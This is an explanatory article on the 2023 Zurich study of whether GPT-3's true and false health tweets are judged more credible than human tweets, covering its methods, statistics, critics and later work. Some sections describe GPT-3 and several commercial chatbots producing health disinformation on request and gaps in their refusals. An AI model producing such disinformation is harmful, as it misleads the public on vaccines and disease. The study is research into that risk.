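# Are GPT-3's tweets more credible than human ones? The 2023 study by Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani

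## How the study was run and what it found

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) found that their 697 participants judged tweets written by GPT-3 to be accurate more often than tweets written by Twitter users, whether the tweets were true or false. Participants also could not tell which tweets came from GPT-3 and which from a person.

The paper appeared in the journal *Science Advances* on 28 June 2023. Its authors came from medical ethics rather than computing. According to the University of Zurich's news release, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*, postdoctoral researchers Giovanni Spitale and Federico Germani led the work with Nikola Biller-Andorno, who headed their institute for medical ethics and history. Their main concern was public health, and most of the tweets in the experiment deal with vaccines, COVID-19 and other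 medical subjects.

### GPT-3 and the worry about disinformation

GPT-3 was a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. OpenAI introduced it in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design. A user could describe a task in plain words, or show GPT-3 a few examples, and get usable text without training the model further. When the Zurich group ran its survey in the autumn of 2022, GPT-3 was still among the strongest text generators the public could use. ChatGPT came out that November. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3 with several generations of far more capable models, so the study's results describe the technology of 2022.

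Some evidence already suggested that readers could not recognise GPT-3's writing. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines from a news website and showed about 80 Americans either the original article or one that GPT-3 had written to fit the headline. Participants identified the source correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With articles from a deliberately poor model, they were right 86% of the time. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. Brown and colleagues also found that when they gave GPT-3 only the opening sentence of a news story, it often continued the sentence as if it were a tweet, adding replies and follow-up posts.

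Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns before the public could use the model. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* found that GPT-3 did best at producing many short, varied messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. In a test of persuasion, the share of survey respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. CSET's researchers believed that governments such as China's and Russia's were well able to deploy such a model. They thought finding the computing power to train and run one would be harder, but almost certainly possible.

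Spitale and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-3 could produce the same health falsehoods that already circulated online, "just much faster, at higher rates, and with less cost involved," as one of them told Fast Company. They were writing during what the World Health Organization called an infodemic, the flood of false claims that accompanied the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose Twitter because many of its users go there for news and because its programming interface made it easy to run bots, accounts that post without human supervision. By one estimate they cite, bots were about 5% of Twitter's users but posted 20 to 29% of its content.

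The group also saw a possible benefit. If GPT-3 could write convincing false tweets, it might also write convincing true ones that health authorities could use, so the group tested both kinds.

### How the researchers made and chose the tweets

The researchers used four types of tweet. They called a tweet "organic" if it came from Twitter and "synthetic" if GPT-3 wrote it for the study. Both groups included true and false tweets.

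All the tweets came from 11 topics on which false claims are common:

- climate change
- vaccine safety
- the theory of evolution
- COVID-19
- the safety of masks
- vaccines and autism
- homeopathic treatments for cancer
- the flat Earth
- 5G technology and COVID-19
- antibiotics and viral infections
- the claim that COVID-19 is the same as influenza

Spitale and colleagues started with 14 topics, according to their January 2023 preprint, which gives more detail on methods than the journal article. They dropped three (Bill Gates and population control, "inferior human races" and moral AI) after they searched for organic tweets and found ten on one of these topics and none on the other two. They excluded some topics because there were too few tweets, and others because the tweets were too ambiguous to call true or false.

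The researchers generated the synthetic tweets by sending GPT-3 short written instructions (prompts) through OpenAI's programming interface. One prompt read "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real." They requested ten true tweets and ten false ones for each topic. They had adjusted the model's settings by trial and error until the output resembled social media posts, and they removed sentences cut off by the length limit. GPT-3 did not always follow the prompts, especially those for false tweets, and the researchers used only texts that matched the request. The tweets varied in tone. One read "The earth is flat because it's easier to draw that way!", while others read like a health agency's leaflet.

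Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani do not say in the paper which version of GPT-3 they used. By 2022 OpenAI offered several versions that behaved rather differently, including some it had trained further to follow instructions.

For the organic tweets, the researchers used Twitter's advanced search to collect recent posts on the same topics. They aimed for 50 per topic and reached or nearly reached that number for every topic except homeopathy and cancer, where they found 30. They assumed people had written all of these tweets but acknowledge that a few might have come from AI tools.

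Germani and Spitale then sorted the tweets into true and false. Each assessed them independently against current scientific knowledge, and the two then reviewed their assessments together. Only tweets they agreed on could be used in the survey. They counted a tweet as false if any of its claims was wrong. They also used "disinformation" broadly, for any false, partly false or misleading content, whether or not its author meant to deceive. Many other writers reserve that word for deliberate falsehood and call the rest misinformation.

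From this stock the researchers picked five organic true, five organic false, five synthetic true and five synthetic false tweets for each topic, which made 20 per topic and 220 in all. A program turned each one into an image that looked like a real tweet, with a random invented name and username such as "John S." and @john_s. Respondents therefore had to judge each tweet by its text, without seeing the author's profile, picture or earlier posts.

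### The survey and the people who took it

Each respondent saw 11 tweets, one from each topic. The survey software picked each tweet at random from the topic's 20 and shuffled the order of the topics. Respondents said whether each tweet was accurate or contained disinformation, and whether a real person or an AI had written it. Neither question had an "unsure" option.

The survey also asked for respondents' nationality, age, sex and education, and asked them before and after the test how confident they were in their own judgment. To keep people from dropping out, the researchers presented the survey as a quiz and promised everyone their scores at the end.

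The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements and, as far as the paper records, did not pay them. A pilot version ran from 4 to 13 October 2022 under the title "True or False? Organic or synthetic?" and cost about €123. It drew too many women and too few people aged 18 to 54. For the main survey, in October and November 2022, the researchers bought ten advertising campaigns for about €492 and aimed several of them at men and at younger users in English-speaking countries.

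The main survey received 869 responses. The researchers discarded 157 that were incomplete and 15 that took less than 170.5 seconds, their estimate of the time a fast reader would need, which left 697. Most respondents lived in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the United States or Ireland. More were women than men, many were between 42 and 76 years old, and the most common level of education was a bachelor's degree. The sample does not represent any country's population and was not meant to, since the researchers wanted active social media users. Each respondent judged 11 tweets, so the survey produced nearly 7,700 judgments on each question, or about 35 per tweet.

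The researchers registered their plan publicly on the Open Science Framework before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a hypothesis to fit the results. Their primary hypothesis was that disinformation is more credible when produced by a machine than by a human. Their secondary hypotheses included that the same is true of accurate information, and that people can tell the two sources apart. Two more hypotheses concerned respondents' confidence.

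In the pilot, respondents recognised 89% of organic false tweets as false and 86% of synthetic ones. The researchers calculated that to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, they needed 2,181 judgments of false tweets, and therefore at least 449 respondents. They ended up with about 50% more respondents than that.

### Which tweets people judged accurate

The main measure was the disinformation recognition score, the share of tweets that a respondent correctly classed as accurate or as disinformation. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every answer matched Germani and Spitale's classification. Each respondent counted as one observation in the analysis.

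| | Organic tweets | Synthetic tweets | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tweets recognised as false | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.0032 |
| True tweets recognised as true | 0.72 | 0.84 | below 0.0001 |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sources did not really differ. Both gaps are statistically significant by the usual standard of 0.05.

Here, "more credible" means that respondents judged a larger share of GPT-3's tweets accurate, whether the tweets were true or false. For true tweets, that share is the score itself. For false tweets, it is the remainder, since everyone who failed to recognise a false tweet had called it accurate. Respondents judged 84% of synthetic true tweets accurate and 72% of organic ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. For false tweets, the shares were 11% and 8%, a gap of 3 points. In the pilot, the gaps were almost the same, at 14 points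 for true tweets and 3 for false ones.

Readers end up better informed if they accept more true tweets and worse informed if they accept more false ones. The gap for true tweets was four times as large as the gap for false ones, so respondents classified GPT-3's tweets correctly more often overall (0.87 against 0.82 for organic tweets). Spitale and colleagues call the effect for false tweets small. In this experiment, "credible" means only that a respondent who had been told to look out for disinformation clicked "accurate". The survey did not measure whether respondents changed their minds about vaccines or would have shared the tweets.

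Respondents were good at spotting falsehoods from either source. They recognised 91% of false tweets but only 78% of true ones, so they more often erred by rejecting accurate tweets. They misjudged organic true tweets most often, both overall and in most topics. The preprint lists three true tweets that fewer than a quarter of their readers accepted. One read "Vaccines are safe and effective". In another, the writer thanked someone, described a stepmother who had died of cancer after trusting "all this stuff", and called homeopathy predatory. Without the surrounding conversation, a reader has to work out what the writer is for and against, and whether a personal story can be "accurate" at all. GPT-3's true tweets tended to state the scientific position outright.

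Response times fit this explanation. People spent an average of 29.1 seconds on an organic true tweet, 23.3 on an organic false one, 21.0 on a synthetic true one and 19.9 on a synthetic false one. The four types had about the same number of characters, so length cannot account for the difference. Spitale and colleagues take the shorter times as a sign that GPT-3's text was easier to read and understand.

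Education had a small effect on scores. Respondents with doctorates scored higher than those with master's degrees, who scored higher than those with bachelor's degrees.

### Whether people could tell who wrote a tweet

For the second question, the researchers calculated an AI recognition score from 0 to 1, the share of tweets whose source respondents identified correctly. Guessing would give 0.5, and the average over all tweets was 0.50. The average was the same for true and false tweets. The results therefore did not support the hypothesis that people can tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones.

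The scores for the four types look less even, but they need careful reading. When a respondent answers "real person", the answer is correct for an organic tweet and wrong for a synthetic one. Someone who gave that answer every time would score 1 on organic tweets and 0 on synthetic tweets without any ability to distinguish them. The share of "real person" answers shows more plainly what people did:

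| Type of tweet | AI recognition score | Judged to be by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Organic true | 0.67 | 67% |
| Synthetic true | 0.34 | 66% |
| Organic false | 0.60 | 60% |
| Synthetic false | 0.40 | 60% |

Respondents guessed "real person" equally often for tweets written by GPT-3 and by people. They gave that answer somewhat more often for true tweets than for false ones, so the content of a tweet seems to have influenced their guesses. Adults under about 40 identified the source correctly slightly more often than older respondents.

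Some press coverage made a stronger claim. Dolan (2023), in *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media*, quoted Germani as saying that participants judged AI-written text to be human more often than text written by an actual person, which he called the study's most surprising discovery. Fox News repeated the claim in its headline, *AI appears more human on social media than actual humans*. The published scores do not support it, because respondents answered "real person" 63% of the time for both synthetic and organic tweets.

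The pilot results did differ in the direction Germani described. The scores of 0.59 for organic tweets and 0.315 for synthetic tweets mean that people attributed about 59% of the organic tweets and about 69% of the synthetic tweets to a person. That difference disappeared in the main survey, which had two and a half times as many respondents.

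## What the authors conclude and what sceptics answer

Spitale and colleagues call GPT-3 a "double-edge sword" because it both informed and disinformed better than Twitter users did. Their proposals about health campaigns, training data and access to AI models go well beyond the survey. Sceptics doubt that a small difference in credibility changes much outside a survey.

### Why a small gap might matter

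The Zurich group attributes the result to GPT-3's clearer writing. In Fast Company Middle East's *People believe GPT-3-created disinformation more readily than human-generated disinformation*, Spitale said his own hunch was that GPT-3 always builds its arguments in much the same way, whether the content is true or false. He also said that the result for false tweets surprised him, since the team had mainly wanted to know whether people could recognise AI text. That is hard to reconcile with the registered plan, whose primary hypothesis predicted this result.

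The researchers did not test this explanation. It fits the true tweets better than the false ones, because clear writing should also make a false claim easier to recognise. Respondents judged GPT-3's false tweets fastest and still rejected most of them. Researchers could test the explanation directly by having people rewrite the organic tweets in GPT-3's regular style and repeating the comparison.

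Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that in a sample this large even small differences are highly significant, and they urge caution. They still consider the gap meaningful, because small differences add up over many messages and newer models might widen them. If the survey's rates held on Twitter, people would believe false tweets about 80,000 times per million readings when humans wrote them, and about 110,000 times when GPT-3 did.

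That is an increase of a little more than a third. A propagandist who doubled the number of false tweets people read would gain more than one who only switched from human writers to GPT-3. Using AI to produce more text could therefore cause trouble even if the gap were zero. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed propaganda site, which found that AI tools greatly increased the site's output while its articles remained as credible and persuasive as before.

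### GPT-3 as writer, people as checkers

Spitale and colleagues propose that, for health campaigns, GPT-3 should draft messages from carefully written instructions and trained people should check them for accuracy. They say this reverses the usual view, which is that people should write information and AI should help to check it.

The argument for letting GPT-3 write is based on the 12-point advantage of its true tweets. Support for using human checkers comes from a separate test, in which the researchers asked GPT-3 whether the tweets in the survey were accurate. It was about as good as the respondents at identifying false tweets (89% against 90%) but worse at identifying true ones (64% against 78%).

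These figures may not cover the same tweets. The main text of the journal article describes a test on all 220 tweets, while a caption mentions only organic ones. In their preprint, Spitale and colleagues compare the same GPT-3 results with 72% and 92%, the respondents' scores for organic tweets alone. If GPT-3 judged only organic tweets, it trailed the respondents on true tweets by 8 points rather than 14. The results also varied by topic. GPT-3 did better than the respondents at recognising true tweets about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and at recognising false tweets on five topics, including COVID-19 and masks.

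The researchers infer that people with training might do much better than their respondents. This is plausible, but it is an assumption, because they tested no trained checkers.

The larger difficulty concerns the writing. Spitale and colleagues compared GPT-3 with random Twitter users, whereas a health agency would be choosing between GPT-3 and its own professional writers. They acknowledge that they did not compare GPT-3's tweets with those of public health institutions, and say that doing so could confirm or falsify their model. The University of Zurich's news release omits this caveat and presents campaigns written by AI and checked by humans as more effective in a health crisis.

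The authors also tie the proposal to the model they tested. If a later model judged accuracy better than people do, they would no longer have their reason for leaving the checking to people alone.

### Why GPT-3 sometimes failed to write falsehoods

The researchers asked GPT-3 for a true tweet 101 times and got one 99 times. They asked for a false tweet 102 times and got one 80 times. They call the share of fulfilled requests the "obedience" rate, in quotation marks because GPT-3 has no intentions. For false tweets, the preprint shows that the rate depended heavily on the topic:

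| Topic | Requests for a false tweet that GPT-3 fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 10 of 10 |
| Vaccine safety | 10 of 10 |
| Theory of evolution | 10 of 10 |
| 5G and COVID-19 | 10 of 10 |
| Antibiotics and viral infections | 8 of 9 |
| Mask safety | 8 of 10 |
| COVID-19 the same as influenza | 3 of 4 |
| COVID-19 | 7 of 10 |
| Flat Earth | 6 of 10 |
| Homeopathy and cancer | 5 of 9 |
| Vaccines and autism | 3 of 10 |

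The researchers put five false GPT-3 tweets on each topic into the survey, but the table shows only three on vaccines and autism and three on influenza.

Spitale and colleagues suppose that GPT-3's training text contained more debunking of a link between vaccines and autism than of other myths. Because GPT-3 predicts likely text, it would then tend to reproduce that debunking. They therefore recommend that developers verify the information they train on, let outsiders inspect where it came from, and build models that report their sources.

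The researchers did not examine the training text, and they made only ten requests per topic. They also need to explain why GPT-3 wrote a false tweet about vaccine safety every time, even though rebuttals of anti-vaccine claims are common online. Another possible cause is the further training that OpenAI gave some versions of GPT-3. Vetting the training text might also achieve less than the researchers hope, since a model trained only on true statements about vaccines could still write a false one by negating them.

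In a later study, *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025), the Zurich team found that newer OpenAI models, up to GPT-4, produced disinformation on request more often than older ones.

By late 2025, whether a chatbot would produce health disinformation depended on which company made it. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi and colleagues (2026) sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six chatbots over four days in November 2025. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that sunscreen causes cancer. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact without a correction or warning.

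ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, but the other four chatbots had large gaps in their safeguards. Of the 30 requests that asked for a falsehood directly, Copilot and Meta AI each fulfilled 14 (47%) and Grok fulfilled 19 (63%). Gemini refused all 30 but produced disinformation in other parts of the test. The researchers found that ChatGPT and Gemini had improved on direct requests since a similar test in 2023, and that Claude had again produced no disinformation. Copilot, which had refused every direct request in 2023, had become worse.

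ChatGPT and Copilot ran closely related OpenAI models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5), yet one refused every request and the other fulfilled almost half of the direct ones. Later safety training, or filters that each company adds to its own product, could explain the gap, but differences in the original training text probably cannot. So developers can build chatbots that reliably refuse such requests, but apparently by means other than the vetting of training text that the Zurich group recommended.

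### Confidence in spotting AI text

Respondents rated how easy they found it to recognise disinformation and AI text, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). They gave one rating for each before the quiz and another after it, before they saw their scores. For disinformation, the average rose from 3.05 to 3.49. For AI text, it fell from about 2.7 to 1.7. (The authors give the starting figure as 2.69 in one place and 2.79 in another.) The authors had registered the hypothesis that both would rise.

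Spitale and colleagues explain the rise by inoculation theory, which holds that people who meet falsehoods critically become better at resisting them. They propose "resignation theory" to explain the fall. When people face a lot of information and cannot tell where it comes from, they may feel overwhelmed and stop evaluating it. They may then rely on simple cues, such as the emotions a message stirs up.

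The authors also consider that respondents may have underestimated GPT-3 at first, or that the survey may have made them warier of all text. They discuss the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. They prefer their own theory, partly because some researchers regard that effect as a statistical artefact.

A simpler explanation is that respondents learned how hard the task was by trying it. They had done no better than guessing, so they were right to call it very difficult afterwards. The researchers measured neither effort nor apathy, so the study doesn't show that respondents gave up. General resignation also fits poorly with the other result, since the same people became more confident that they could spot disinformation.

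In the preprint's supplement, Spitale and colleagues found no relation between respondents' AI recognition scores and the change in their confidence in recognising AI text, as one would expect if those scores were mostly luck. For disinformation, people with higher scores gained slightly more confidence. This suggests some awareness of how well they were doing, but the researchers did not test whether anyone's skill improved.

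### Restricting access

In their most far-reaching proposal, Spitale and colleagues write that until there are efficient ways to identify disinformation, it might be necessary to license models like GPT-3 only to trusted users, such as research institutions, or to limit what the models can be used for. In the University of Zurich's news release, Biller-Andorno called for proactive regulation. Spitale told Fast Company Middle East that regulators were not moving fast enough.

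The survey offers little support for licensing in particular, because it contains no evidence on how many people would misuse such a model, whether a licence would stop them, or what everyone else would lose. The authors make the proposal under the heading "The genie is out of the bottle", which raises the question of what a licence could still control.

Spitale, Germani and Biller-Andorno later took up that difficulty in *Disruptive Technologies and Open Science* (2024). They write that the genie "cannot be re-contained" and that people are already adapting openly released models in countless variations. They also argue that limiting technological progress to a select few adds to injustice, which is hard to reconcile with licensing models to a few institutions. But they see openness as a means to other ends, and say researchers should not openly release work that threatens humanity's survival,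 fails to improve people's lives or fails to widen access to knowledge. They still call for careful regulation.

### The sceptics' case

Jon Roozenbeek, a misinformation researcher at the University of Cambridge, said in 2023 that a slightly more persuasive tweet does not make everyone open to manipulation. Anyone who wants to spread such tweets still has to get past moderation and detection.

Spitale and colleagues are less hopeful about detection. GPT-3 was no better than people at distinguishing synthetic tweets from organic ones, and the authors warn that identifying AI text may soon be "a hopeless battle to fight". But their evidence concerns only text, and a platform can also check how old an account is, how often it posts and which other accounts it acts with.

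Roozenbeek has doubts about single tweets, but he also studies organised propaganda. He co-authored *How cyborg propaganda reshapes collective action* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026).

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make a broader argument that bears directly on the claim that small gaps add up, though they were not replying to the Zurich study. They point out that false content is already plentiful, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small and very active group consumes most of it. These people have the same access as everyone else but differ in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. Conspiracy theories are also easy to find across the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries. If demand is the limit, extra supply will find few new readers. Attention is limited too, and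 a false tweet has no effect if nobody sees it.

This weakens the argument from scale. The effect of false tweets depends on how often people read them, and GPT-3 makes it much easier to produce more tweets than to reach more readers. The Zurich group guaranteed each tweet about 35 readings by putting it in a quiz.

On quality, Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that people who spread misinformation could already have made it look more reliable, but may choose not to because polish can make a message less accessible or authentic. Better tools also help reliable sources. People consume far more reliable content than misinformation, so the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before people consumed more of it.

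The Zurich results fit this last point, since GPT-3's advantage was 12 percentage points for true tweets and only 3 for false ones. Proportionally, the advantage was larger for false tweets, at more than a third compared with about a sixth for true ones, but that is still only a little over twice as large. The comparison is rough, because a tweet's appeal to readers on Twitter is not the same as its acceptance in a quiz.

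The sceptics' argument is weaker where harm doesn't show up in averages. A small group that seeks out falsehoods can still endanger others if its members refuse vaccines during an outbreak. Simon, Altay and Mercier also rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they accept that AI might do more damage elsewhere.

Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), they conclude that the large effects many people had predicted for AI did not occur, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more. They add that the source of a message matters more than its quality. A poor smartphone video shared by the BBC, for example, will have more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user. The Zurich group removed this cue by giving every tweet an invented author.

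In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier knew of no argument that AI would help misinformation vastly more than reliable news. Simon and Altay now assume that cheaper, better content does help producers of misinformation proportionally more, though they do not estimate how much more. News organisations risk their reputations when AI makes errors, while people who spread falsehoods have little to lose. Newsrooms also have more money, so the savings matter less to them. Simon and Altay still doubt that better-made falsehoods persuade more people.

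They make an exception for situations where little other information is available, in which AI content could have a stronger effect. This matters for public health because information can be scarce in the first weeks of a new epidemic. Other researchers see a wider danger. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, an international panel that drew on 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants judged text to be the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI.

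The disagreement is about what the 3-point gap for false tweets measures, whether a similar gap appears with other models, texts and readers, and whether it affects what people believe and do outside a quiz.

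## Whether the gap for false tweets shows what the title says

The paper's title says that GPT-3 disinforms us better than humans do. The evidence is a gap of 3 percentage points for false tweets, which is modest in raw numbers. The 697 respondents each judged 11 tweets, which makes 7,667 judgments, or about 1,917 for each of the four types. At the published rates, respondents accepted false tweets written by people about 153 times and false tweets written by GPT-3 about 211 times. The difference is about 58 mistakes, or one for every 12 respondents.

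### How large the gap is

Some press reports gave the gap as 3%, while Fast Company Middle East wrote that belief in AI-generated disinformation was 37.5% higher. Both figures come from the shares of false tweets that respondents accepted, 8% for organic tweets and 11% for synthetic ones. The difference is 3 percentage points, which is 37.5% of 8%. Because the authors rounded their scores to two decimal places, the true relative increase could be anywhere from about 24% to 53%.

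Fast Company Middle East also wrote that 11% of participants took AI-generated disinformation for the truth, but the 11% is a share of judgments. Most respondents saw two or three of GPT-3's false tweets, so the share of people who believed at least one was probably higher.

Papers that cite the study also describe the gap in different ways. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments in this field, calls GPT-3's falsehoods "slightly more likely to fool readers" and notes that spotting misinformation is not in itself a measure of persuasion. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* treats the same two scores as a sign that the model "was better at misinforming people".

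Spitale and colleagues call the effect small but argue that small differences add up over many messages. That argument works only if the gap holds for GPT-3's false tweets in general, not just the ones in the survey.

### From 110 tweets to GPT-3 in general

The main test counts each respondent as one observation, so it shows whether other people would probably react to these tweets in the same way. The title makes a claim about what GPT-3 writes, and the sample for that claim is 55 false tweets by GPT-3 and 55 by people. Adding respondents would make the results for those 110 tweets more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the gap extends to other tweets GPT-3 might write. The pilot doesn't show this either, because although it had the same 3-point gap, it apparently used the same tweets.

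The preprint includes a tweet-level analysis, which counts each tweet as one observation. With true and false tweets pooled, it found no significant difference between human and GPT-3 tweets in how often respondents classified them correctly. Respondents classified GPT-3's true tweets correctly more often than human ones and its false tweets less often, so pooling partly cancels the two gaps and the result does not refute the title. But the choice of unit matters a lot, since the same pooled gap had a P value below 0.0001 when Spitale and colleagues counted respondents instead of tweets.

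For false tweets alone, the caption reports that respondents recognised the organic ones best, but gives no test result for that comparison. The authors still describe the whole analysis as confirming their main finding.

Two false tweets that the preprint lists separately allow a rough calculation. They are the only false tweets that more than three quarters of their readers judged accurate. The two are nearly identical, both warning that a face mask "may give you a false sense of security" and keep you from taking necessary precautions against COVID-19.

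GPT-3 very probably wrote these two tweets, although the authors do not say who did. On mask safety, respondents recognised the organic false tweets best of all four types and GPT-3's false tweets worst. That would be very unlikely if people had written the two tweets that fooled almost everyone. One would also expect repeated wording from a model that received the same prompt ten times.

If GPT-3 wrote both mask tweets, the scores of its 55 false tweets varied widely, with a standard deviation of at least 13 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two sets of tweets is then about 1.9 points. A gap of 3 points is about 1.6 standard errors, below the 2 or so normally needed for statistical significance. The data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 7 points. The result is much the same if people wrote one or both of the mask tweets.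 The survey is therefore good evidence of a gap for these particular tweets, but only weak evidence of one for GPT-3's false tweets in general.

The two tweets also account for a large part of the gap. Together they contribute at least 2.7 percentage points of GPT-3's 11% error rate. Without them, respondents would have accepted about 8% of GPT-3's false tweets, the same share as for organic ones.

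Removing tweets after seeing the results is not a fair test, and effective disinformation may sound exactly like a reasonable warning. Still, most of GPT-3's measured advantage on false tweets seems to come from one sentence that it wrote twice.

The preprint's results by topic also show that the gap was not consistent. In six of the 11 topics, respondents recognised GPT-3's false tweets better than the human ones:

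- climate change
- the theory of evolution
- COVID-19
- vaccines and autism
- the flat Earth
- 5G technology and COVID-19

GPT-3's false tweets were more credible than the human ones in the other five topics, which include masks, antibiotics and vaccine safety. Each topic's average covers only five tweets of each type, so the results for single topics are unreliable. But they do not suggest that GPT-3 was generally good at writing believable falsehoods.

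### What the sample size allowed

The researchers' target was 2,181 judgments of false tweets. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

Here d is the gap to be detected (0.03), and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups. The other two numbers stand for the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting the gap. With a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups, the formula gives almost exactly the researchers' total.

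That standard deviation is too low for single judgments. A yes-or-no answer that is right 86% of the time, as in the pilot, has a standard deviation of √(0.86 × 0.14), or about 0.35. The figure for organic false tweets is 0.31. With these values, the formula requires about 3,800 judgments. The main survey collected about 3,830 judgments of false tweets, so it turned out to be just large enough by this standard.

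However, the formula also treats every judgment as independent. In the survey, each tweet received about 35 judgments, and each respondent judged five or six false tweets. If a false tweet is unusually convincing, most of its readers misjudge it, so their 35 answers contain much less information than answers about 35 different tweets. To settle the question about GPT-3, the researchers would have needed more tweets rather than more respondents.

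Individual respondents' scores are also crude. Each person saw an average of 2.75 tweets of each type, so many scores were based on two or three answers. Because the software drew the tweets at random, about 4% of respondents (some 29 people) would have seen no synthetic false tweets at all. The authors do not explain how they handled such cases.

Spitale and colleagues used a test designed for separate groups of people, although the same respondents judged all four types of tweet. A test that took this into account would have been more sensitive if people who are good at spotting human falsehoods are also good at spotting GPT-3's, which is likely. It would not have solved the problem of the small number of tweets.

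### Telling true from false and leaning towards "accurate"

People may accept more false tweets because they are worse at telling true from false, or because they are more inclined to answer "accurate" whatever they read. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

The calculation uses two proportions. H is the share of true tweets judged accurate, and F is the share of false tweets judged accurate. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

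Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Higher sensitivity means people are better at telling true tweets from false ones. A response bias of zero means they lean neither way, and a positive value means they lean towards calling tweets disinformation.

For organic tweets, H is 0.72 and F is 0.08, which convert to 0.58 and −1.41. Sensitivity is therefore 0.58 + 1.41 = 1.99. For synthetic tweets, H is 0.84 and F is 0.11, which convert to 0.99 and −1.23, so sensitivity is 2.22.

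| | Organic tweets | Synthetic tweets |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets judged accurate | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets judged accurate | 8% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| Response bias | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Respondents were slightly better at telling true tweets from false ones when GPT-3 had written them. They accepted more of GPT-3's false tweets because they were less suspicious of its tweets than of human ones. If they had been equally suspicious of both, they would have accepted about 6% of GPT-3's false tweets, less than the 8% of false human tweets they did accept.

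This calculation uses the published averages and is not a result reported in the paper. It assumes that the formulas work for data averaged over many people and tweets. The small difference in sensitivity also depends on the same limited set of tweets as the other results. A proper analysis would use the individual answers.

The averages fit a simple explanation, that GPT-3's tweets sounded more trustworthy whether they were true or false. "Disinforms us better" suggests something more specific, that GPT-3 was good at making falsehoods look true. Someone spreading falsehoods benefits under either explanation, because more readers accept the message. But the simpler one means that GPT-3's writing did not make it harder for readers to tell true tweets from false ones in this survey.

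### Which tweets the researchers compared

The survey compared GPT-3 with random Twitter users, not with people who run disinformation campaigns. A professional propagandist might write more convincing falsehoods than either. Spitale and colleagues suggest comparing GPT-3 with public health institutions, but that would test only its true tweets. Supporting the claim about disinformation would require a similar comparison with skilled propagandists, which they do not suggest.

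The researchers also tuned the model and discarded unsuitable synthetic tweets, so the survey measured GPT-3 together with a human editor. This selection is realistic, because someone running a campaign could do the same. The researchers selected the organic tweets too, keeping those they could clearly classify. They do not say in either version of the paper how they chose the final five of each type from the tweets that qualified.

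On vaccines and autism, and again on COVID-19 and influenza, the preprint reports two fewer false GPT-3 tweets than the survey needed. Neither version of the paper explains the shortfall. The figures for true tweets are also unclear, because the preprint gives ten for 11 topics, and the totals imply that the missing figure is three out of three.

The researchers may have made further requests without counting them. The missing tweets on vaccines and autism are unlikely to have created the gap, since respondents recognised GPT-3's false tweets on that topic especially well.

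Some of the labels are open to dispute. The two mask tweets say that a mask "may" give a false sense of security. This is a claim about behaviour, and someone who believes that masks work could accept it. Spitale and colleagues would answer that both assessors agreed on every label and that their definition of disinformation covers misleading content. That is a reasonable defence of the label, but it does not show that the readers who clicked "accurate" had been deceived about masks.

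Some true tweets had a related problem. One described the theory behind homeopathy ("like cures like") and then said it had no scientific basis. Fewer than a quarter of readers accepted this tweet as true, and some readers may have been judging the theory instead of the tweet. This ambiguity affects the comparison only if it was more common in tweets from one source than from the other, and the published figures do not show whether it was.

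Published reviews have mostly questioned how widely the result applies. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* accepts the finding for short texts but notes that it does not show that AI is more persuasive across all health topics or forms of communication. This caution is justified, since *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024) reports the opposite result for fake news.

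### The quiz and its audience

Spitale and colleagues list the lack of any real account behind the tweets among their limitations and call for studies in more natural settings.

They also describe how a propagandist could supply some of the missing context. GPT-3 could first invent profiles of fictional people and then write tweets in their voices. They did not test this, so it is unclear whether an account's profile would widen or close the gap.

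The quiz format also made people unusually alert to falsehoods, and about half of the tweets they saw were false. People scrolling through a feed rarely stop to classify each post. They might accept far more falsehoods there than the 8% and 11% in the survey, but the data don't show whether GPT-3's advantage would grow or shrink. Germani similarly told Dolan that the experiment took place in a controlled environment and that larger studies on social media platforms would be needed to show how AI-generated information affects behaviour.

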